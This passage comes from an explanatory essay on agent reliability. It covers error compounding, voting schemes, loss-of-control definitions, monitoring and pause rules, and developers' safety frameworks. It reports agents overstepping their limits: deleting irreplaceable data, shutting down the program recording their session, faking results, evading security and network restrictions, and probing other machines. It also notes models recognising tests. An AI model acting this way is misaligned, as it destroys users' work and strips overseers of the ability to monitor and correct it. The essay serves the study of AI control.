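These assumptions fit a language model poorly. Its training text comes from many writers who would each continue the same sentence differently, and when experts act at random, error that grows with the square of the length can be unavoidable. The result also assumes that one of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's. Foster and colleagues accept that plain imitation is often unstable in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether errors in a language model fade or compound.

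### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives tasks to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line. People have also done these tasks or estimated how long they would take, so METR can find the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task.

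In this model, each agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. An error usually ends the attempt because the agent seldom recovers, but the chance of failure in the next minute does not depend on how long the agent has already worked.

The model also predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the model predicted 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks on which models reached 80% success were four to six times shorter than those on which they reached 50%. The fit was therefore rough, and Ord called the evidence only suggestive. He also warned that the fit might not extend beyond METR's 170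 tasks.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the hypothesis and accepted a newer analysis that fitted a curve in which the failure rate can change over time. For every model, the best fit was a falling rate. The rate fell even faster for people, so they would do better than AI agents on very long tasks even if both had the same half-life.

A failure rate that falls during a task would ease concern about accumulating errors, but success curves can't show that this happens. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average failure rate in the first minute is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at hard tasks have failed and nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy ones, so the average rate is 1.5%, even though the rate within each task has stayed the same.

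Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves METR fits are compatible with a constant or rising failure rate within each task, and uses repeated runs to tell the possibilities apart. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a 30-minute task as once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second half hour than in the first, so it is more likely to succeed once at the 60-minute task than twice at the 30-minute one.

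In METR's records of about 64,000 runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. The older of METR's two data releases suggested a rising rate for its five strongest models. The newer release gave mixed results, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had actually been timed. The method also treats a long task as a short one continued, an assumption that nobody can check with these data. An apparent rise might mean only that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as difficult for an AI. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao says he checked it.

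This uncertainty matters most to people who need high reliability. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. In one set of tasks, two of the setups scored about a fifth as much on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model affects how quickly its performance declines as tasks get longer. A constant chance of failure at each step would also produce a decline like this, so the test does not show that errors compound.

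### Do errors lead to more errors?

Researchers can test directly whether errors compound by planting errors and watching what follows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

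Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate would not explain this result. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline came from new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

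To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, some of them wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. A language model continues a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors. Making the models larger did not solve this problem, and telling them to check their own answers did not solve it completely.

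Two changes did help. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. In models without such training, deleting the history reduced the effect of earlier errors. Both changes probably worked because the model no longer relied on those errors. Sinha and colleagues found that the written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. An agent at work can't always ignore its earlier errors, since they may be in a company's files as well as in its conversation.

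They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. These models are now over a year old, and the task is far simpler than most work.

A newer experiment tests separately whether a model makes errors and whether it corrects them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process 400 records one at a time and number each answer. It made no numbering errors across 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one earlier answer so that its number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and still had not corrected the error 20 steps later. When a correct reminder of the count came before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

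The model had passed a zero-error test for 8,000 steps, yet it could not recover from a single error. In terms of the boat, the whole deviation carried over ($a = 1$), and nobody could have seen this until something disturbed the count. When Serval introduced a smaller disturbance by putting irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run. The reminder worked because it was always correct and came from outside, where the model couldn't affect it. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and an overseer who already knew the right answer at every step would have little need for the model.

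For evidence from realistic work, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of agents based on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. The agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and for the software and computer tasks the data also labelled every step as correct or incorrect:

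| Kind of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

After a wrong step, the next one is therefore 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Some of this difference probably comes from task difficulty, because an agent makes more mistakes throughout a hard task. Planting errors ruled out that explanation in the simpler experiments, but nobody planted errors in these runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this literature, rates as moderate the evidence that errors make later errors more likely.

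Even if the whole difference is cause and effect, it doesn't follow that errors grow without limit. Let $e_t$ be the probability that step $t$ is wrong. The software figures give

$$e_{t+1} = 0.374\,e_t + 0.030$$

which is the boat's equation with $a = 0.374$. If nothing else affected the steps, the share of wrong steps would settle at $0.030/(1-0.374)$, or about 4.8%. For computer use, $a$ is 0.528 and the share settles at about 11%. Wrong steps would come in bursts, lasting 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in computer use, and each burst would end.

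The damage from a burst of errors often remains after the errors stop. After their first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs. An agent that deletes a file by mistake may make no further errors, but the file is still gone. Errors can therefore be bounded when the specification covers individual steps but persistent when it covers the final result.

Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended largely on external feedback. Agents that repaired software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the fault. Agents that operated computers usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of their tasks, because they had no comparable way to check a repair. In 84.1% of the failed runs of both kinds, the last step looked correct, so an overseer who checked only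 that step would often have missed the failure.

Checking the whole run is hard to automate. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake, and none found it in more than 26.8% of software runs or 32.3% of computer runs. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. When it chose the best of several attempts by an agent, the success rate on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts works only if someone can discard the others, which is possible for a draft program but not for a payment that has gone through.

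Restarting an agent after a failure can introduce new errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that restored agents have repeated completed actions, including payments. In tests, half or more of simple retries had such duplicate effects. A safe restart needs a record of what the agent has already done in the outside world, stored where the restart will not erase it.

### A million steps without an error

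*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system using correction from outside the model solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a model that makes a mistake in 1% of its moves would fail after about 100 moves.

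Their system, called MAKER, gives every move to a fresh copy of a model that receives only the current position and its instructions, so there is no long history in which errors could build up. MAKER requests the same move repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It also discards badly formatted answers, because the move in them is often wrong too.

If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

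$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For votes that are right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of completing all the moves without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Reaching a four-vote lead takes only about four votes per move. MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that do not write out their reasoning. As with Shannon's repeated bits, repetition makes an error very unlikely but not impossible.

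The result shows that an error rate of 1% per step need not make a long task fail. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. Meyerson and colleagues divided it into steps themselves and left open how a system could do so on its own. Each step has a right answer that the copies can agree on, and nothing changes while they vote. Meyerson and colleagues also acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Most work that people would give to an agent, such as negotiating a contract, has none of these features.

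Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose the model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time in one position. Requiring a lead of four votes raises the chance of a wrong move there from 60% to 84%. One such position would probably ruin the whole task, however reliable the model was elsewhere.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a model estimates the price of a house worth \$500,000 many times. Its estimates average \$480,000 and typically lie \$15,000 above or below that average. The error then has a systematic part of \$20,000, which statisticians call bias, and a scattered part of \$15,000. The squares of the two add up to the average squared error:

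$$20{,}000^2 + 15{,}000^2 = 25{,}000^2$$

The square of the scattered part, called the variance, makes up 36% of the total. Averaging thousands of estimates would almost eliminate the scatter, but the average would still be \$20,000 too low.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this share, which they call error-incoherence, in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. They asked questions about science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety, generally at least 30 times each. In all of these settings, the errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were also more scattered than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

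Larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on hard ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, methods such as voting will remain useful as models improve. They also report that combining several answers reduced the share of error that was scattered.

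A model hasn't necessarily become more erratic when variance makes up a larger share of its error. If a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a larger model has 5 of each, variance's share of the error doubles from 25% to 50% even though the variance itself halves. The measure also requires a known right answer, so it suits exam questions and software tests better than an agent's goals. An agent that pursued one harmful goal by a different route each time could look erratic if its actions were compared, but systematic if the results were. Evidence that errors are random also doesn't show that they are small, since an industrial accident can still be a catastrophe.

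METR's data suggest that a large share of agents' failures are systematic. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. In 83% of cases the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. A model therefore fails some tasks almost every time, and running it again would not help. This is compatible with the results of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail the same task every time and make a different mistake on each attempt.

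*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that, if true, would make errors harder to correct in future. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but those errors would lie deeper in the structure of their work, where self-correction is especially bad at reaching them. A larger share of errors would therefore persist, even as the error rate fell. This is still a hypothesis, but there is already good evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

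A second model can supply that information only if it fails for different reasons than the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that rules for approving an agent's actions count independent sources instead of votes. For example, five copies of one model that all approve a payment are close to a single source, while one copy and a bank statement are two sources.

### Harmful actions, and what a share of runs reveals

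Error rates don't measure how much harm the errors do. Rahman and colleagues therefore looked for unsafe actions in all their runs, including those that completed the task. They found 65, none of which the task required. The agent took 97% of these actions without mentioning any risk, and 75% were irreversible. Most destroyed files, data or databases.

In one run the disk was full, so the agent cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run still counted as a success because the agent completed its assigned task. Another agent shut down the program that was recording its session. Some agents faked results, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose them.

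The 2,518 runs contained 65 unsafe actions, so at most 2.6% of runs included one. This figure is uncertain because the AI judges that assessed the actions disagreed more about safety than about anything else. It also comes from benchmark tests, so it does not show how often companies lose data. But about 49 of the 65 actions were beyond repair, so the agents would fail a bounded-error standard that allows only repairable errors, however low the percentage.

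Safety tests often report only such a percentage. Suppose testers run an agent 100 times and it takes an unauthorised action in 8 of those runs. The agent fails the zero-error standard, and the behaviour is not a one-off, since the true rate in that test is between about 4% and 15% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 8% and a company ran the agent on the same kind of work 50 times a day, at least one unauthorised action would occur on about 98% of days.

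The 8% figure does not measure how serious the errors were or whether anyone corrected them. One agent might open a folder it should have left alone, report this and close it again, while another might delete a backup and say that everything went well. If each did this in 8% of runs, they would score the same, but only the first could pass the bounded-error standard. The figure also does not count the unauthorised actions within each run, so eight runs might contain eight such actions or eighty. Errors in ordinary agent runs come in bursts, which suggests that unauthorised actions may well do so too.

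The agent was not necessarily under control in the other 92 runs. It may have had no opportunity to exceed its permissions, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Testers can raise the percentage of runs with violations by switching off safeguards or giving the agent an incentive to take the forbidden action, and lower it by choosing tasks without such an incentive. A reader needs to know which of these conditions applied before comparing two such figures.

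A test of 100 runs provides very little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If no run ended in catastrophe, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance per run was below 3%. Even a much lower average would not help if the one bad run came when the stakes were highest.

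## Standards proposed and used for advanced AI

An AI agent that takes an unauthorised action in 8% of its test runs is out of control by some published definitions and under control by others. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control to include cases where an AI system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". This is close to a zero-error standard, because one broken rule is enough. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". By that definition, an AI system could break rules repeatedly and still be under control, as long as people could stop it.

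*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions with many others and proposes a scale instead of a single cut-off.

### Grading by damage

Their scale has two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Together they give three grades:

| Grade | Kind of event | Cost |
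|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | An existential catastrophe |

"Bounded" means something different here than in the bounded-error standard. An AI-made pandemic that doctors eventually contained would be a bounded loss of control, but no sensible bounded-error standard would permit it.

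To find the grades, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for passages that explain in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the other eight include pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

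The lower threshold comes from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security exercise to decide which events are serious enough to count as national. The minimum was $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake or flood and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They found no published figure for the upper threshold, so its position on their chart is only illustrative. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

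All 12 scenarios would get the same grade if the threshold were $100 million, since even the least costly one exceeds 20 times the higher threshold. The choice would matter for real accidents, because one that cost $500 million would be a Deviation under the higher threshold and a loss of control under the lower one. Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of less costly scenarios that researchers don't mean minor incidents when they talk about losing control. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about dangerous AI naturally choose disasters.

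Both axes of the chart use the same logarithmic score:

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5\times 10^{14})}$$

Damage of $1 million scores 41, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. Few scenarios describe how hard the harm would be to stop, so Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the chart in effect grades events by dollar damage alone. It cannot represent an AI system that has secretly copied itself onto thousands of computers but has not yet done any damage, even though it could be extremely hard to stop.

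### A small unauthorised action and an irreversible one

Two real cases help compare this scale with other definitions. Stix and colleagues describe a user who told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but Operator bought the product without asking. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent with a full disk deleted the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

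Both are Deviations because neither cost anything near $1.4 billion. The deletion was irreversible, but that does not change its classification. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling, without standing the fallen ones up again, and once the folder was deleted there was no further harm to interrupt.

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and reliably achieving goals, so their answer depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. The shopper lost control of one purchase but could probably return it, and kept control of the household budget. The scientist can no longer finish that experiment, but the laboratory may still be able to carry out its research programme.

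One failure does not settle whether someone achieves a goal "reliably". In an example from Chin and colleagues, a piece of equipment must stay within its operating conditions 95% of the time. This requirement allows either 72 minutes outside those conditions every day or 18 days in a row once a year, so a bounded-error standard would also have to state the longest permitted interruption.

Carlsmith defines safety much more narrowly, as avoiding a scenario in which AI systems that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. An AI system goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, deceiving its overseers or trying to escape.

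Neither case comes close to a loss of control in this sense. Ignoring instructions is on Carlsmith's list of worrying behaviours, so the purchase might be a trivial example of going rogue, but it gave the agent no power. Deleting the experiment gained only disk space. Another agent in the same study shut down the program that was recording its session. By Carlsmith's definition, this is the most worrying of the three actions because avoiding supervision is a way to gain power, even though it may have destroyed nothing of value.

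Carlsmith's standard permits any number of small incidents but no takeover, so it is a zero-error standard on a loose specification. It also has a short time horizon. He counts the alignment problem as solved once someone can safely use the main abilities of superintelligent AI agents, provided that no loss of control has happened yet. He accepts that this could come too late to prevent a disaster, for instance if a rogue system is already operating elsewhere. He stops there because people would then have superintelligent help with the remaining risks. His standard is a reasonable goal for research, but by itself it would be a poor standard for overseers because it sets no limit on the hazard rate in later years.

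A bounded-error standard that allows only repairable errors is stricter about the deleted experiment than the standards of Carlsmith or Stix and colleagues. Chin and colleagues do account for what the scientist lost, but they do not treat irreversible losses as a separate class.

### When small harms add up

A threshold for single events can miss harms that accumulate. A thousand accidents that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but each would count as a Deviation. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such risks accumulative, in contrast to decisive risks such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In her account, many AI-caused disruptions weaken economic and political institutions until a further shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

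People can also lose influence without any accident, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states to stop serving human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

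Suppose that each year a city's officials hand over to AI systems 5% of the decisions they still make. Each year's change is small, but after 14 years the officials make fewer than half of the decisions they started with, and after 50 years about 8%.

By Carlsmith's definition, the officials have not lost control, because they gave up their power voluntarily. He accepts that the result could be bad, but thinks researchers have too often confused the problem of preventing AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure things go well if AI systems hold power anyway. The distinction is useful because training an AI system not to seek power would not stop a city from depending on it. But handing over power also makes a later takeover easier. In Carlsmith's example, AI systems can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they already do most of the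 security work. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to drive most security work soon.

Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their review because it is so uncertain, but they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can pinpoint when people lost it, and that minor incidents may be early warnings. They advise keeping AI out of some uses altogether and, elsewhere, giving each system only the access and authority its task requires. Limiting each system does not limit their combined authority, so a thousand systems with modest permissions could still make most of a city's decisions.

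Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, call human control of economies and political systems a fantasy and argue that outsiders can only disturb these systems. Chin and colleagues answer that people control a system, "imperfectly, but meaningfully", when they understand it well enough to steer it reliably towards what they want, an ability that AI could still take away.

Defenders of the bounded-error standard can reply that slow changes leave time for correction. The city's officials could resume making the decisions themselves in any year, provided they still know how. Chin and colleagues list losing skills after long use of AI as one way people lose control. They add that people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. A court that receives large amounts of fabricated evidence becomes worse at reaching verdicts, even though people still decide every case.

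To detect this kind of loss, overseers would have to measure what people can still do as well as what AI systems do wrong. For example, a hospital could switch off its scheduling program for one day each year. If the staff can arrange 95% of the day's appointments by hand in the first year, 85% in the second and 70% in the third, they are losing control even if the program has never made an error. A standard could set a minimum percentage and a maximum time for staff to take the work back.

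The measurements would have to cover all AI systems together, since each might be responsible for only a tiny part of the decline. They would also need a fixed starting year, because comparing each year with the one before makes every step look small. Losing some skills is harmless. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and most people never need to. Somebody therefore has to decide which abilities a society should keep, because measurement can't determine this.

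### What OpenAI has accepted

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The tracked areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model has Critical capability if it could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it needs such safeguards during development too. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

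These criteria focus on errors that cannot be corrected. They are poorly suited to harms that accumulate, because each step is small and usually reversible, and lost influence is hard to measure. OpenAI, for example, handles persuasion outside the framework.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision to tolerate known errors. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it evaded security restrictions. The individual steps had looked acceptable but the whole sequence was not, so the company added a monitor that reads the entire sequence and can pause the session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions but still missed some. OpenAI judged all the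 missed actions to be low in severity and restored limited access.

In one of these "low-severity" cases, the model logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Anyone setting a severity limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the harm an action did or could have done. OpenAI did not publish how many actions were missed or how many would have been too many. It did report finding no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

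In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training with rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments.

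OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the hour that these two limits allow. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

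According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the same speed, the model could take only three or four more actions. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond. Correcting the cause takes much longer than stopping the model. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

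Later in September OpenAI turned to safety cases, which other industries have used for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

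The proposed rules deal mainly with who decides and what happens after a warning. As IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports, several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, whereas the August rule relied on staff to pause it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, since this can make good results misleading. Developers should also set thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

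OpenAI also shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives the delay as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards.

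A difference in scale could justify both this and OpenAI's July decision to restore access to a model that still took some unauthorised actions, though the two appear to conflict. If a model does something unauthorised in one session out of 10,000, staff who run 10,000 sessions a month will see it about once a month. In a product with 100 million sessions a day, it would happen about 10,000 times a day, mostly without anyone from OpenAI watching.

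The November document requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It also recommends training frontier models without live internet access. If one layer of protection fails, the others are meant to compensate, which resembles aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a disaster. OpenAI requires the combined layers to be "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

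Anthropic has similarly relied on judgement. Its pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. Without a number, readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. The company later delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

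### Legal tests of acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires the developer of such a system to reduce its risks through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The developer must also choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them.

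A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain why the risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk passes their own test. Two developers could therefore accept different levels of risk and both comply. The code's deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents apply to telling the authorities, not to correcting the fault.

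The code defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this definition covers Operator's unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading because the code reserves the term "systemic risk" for risks that significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. Their interpretation is legally plausible, but it would allow a developer to comply with this part of the code while its agents made small unauthorised purchases every day.

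OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies both the European definition of systemic risk and California's definition of catastrophic risk. The Californian definition covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It therefore excludes harm that accumulates across incidents.

The tests and decisions fix different things:

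| Test or decision | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Graded loss of control | A severity threshold of about $1.4 billion | How likely such damage may be |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | The kinds of severe harm that require safeguards | When a risk is "sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI's restored access, July 2026 | A severity limit, since all the missed actions were minor | What counts as minor, and how many are too many |
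| OpenAI's alerts, August 2026 | A time limit for stopping suspicious activity | Whether an alert is false |
| OpenAI's safety documentation | Who can veto a training run | Whether the argument is good enough |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No published limit | How reliably a model must stay within its scope |
| Anthropic's sabotage rating | No published limit | The whole rating |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | A duty to set thresholds before testing | The thresholds, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
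| EU code of practice | A duty to define measurable tiers | The tiers, and which risks are acceptable |
| California's law | A severity threshold of 50 people or $1 billion | How likely such an incident may be |

None of these standards sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, as aviation does with its limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The omission is understandable, because a developer could not currently show that it had met such a limit. But developers could measure how many planted violations their monitors miss and how long staff take to stop a model. Publishing those figures would let outsiders check part of developers' judgements about whether their control systems work.

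### Limits on capability

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, the limits would be part of common safety standards and could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit. For the first limit, the evidence would focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

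Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Counting past errors would not reveal this danger, just as people could not tell from nine years of clean logs what Controller B could do. A limit on capability could restrict the harm from the next error, even if nobody can predict that error.

The limit would need a reliable measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step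 reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

A capability limit also doesn't account for what a model can access. A less capable model that runs a power grid could do more harm than a highly capable one on an isolated computer. Apollo Research recommends avoiding, or at least delaying, a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, access and authority for one malfunction to cause a serious loss of control. In that state, society would be safe only if no such malfunction ever occurred, a standard that no complex technology has met, or if other safeguards stopped every one in time.
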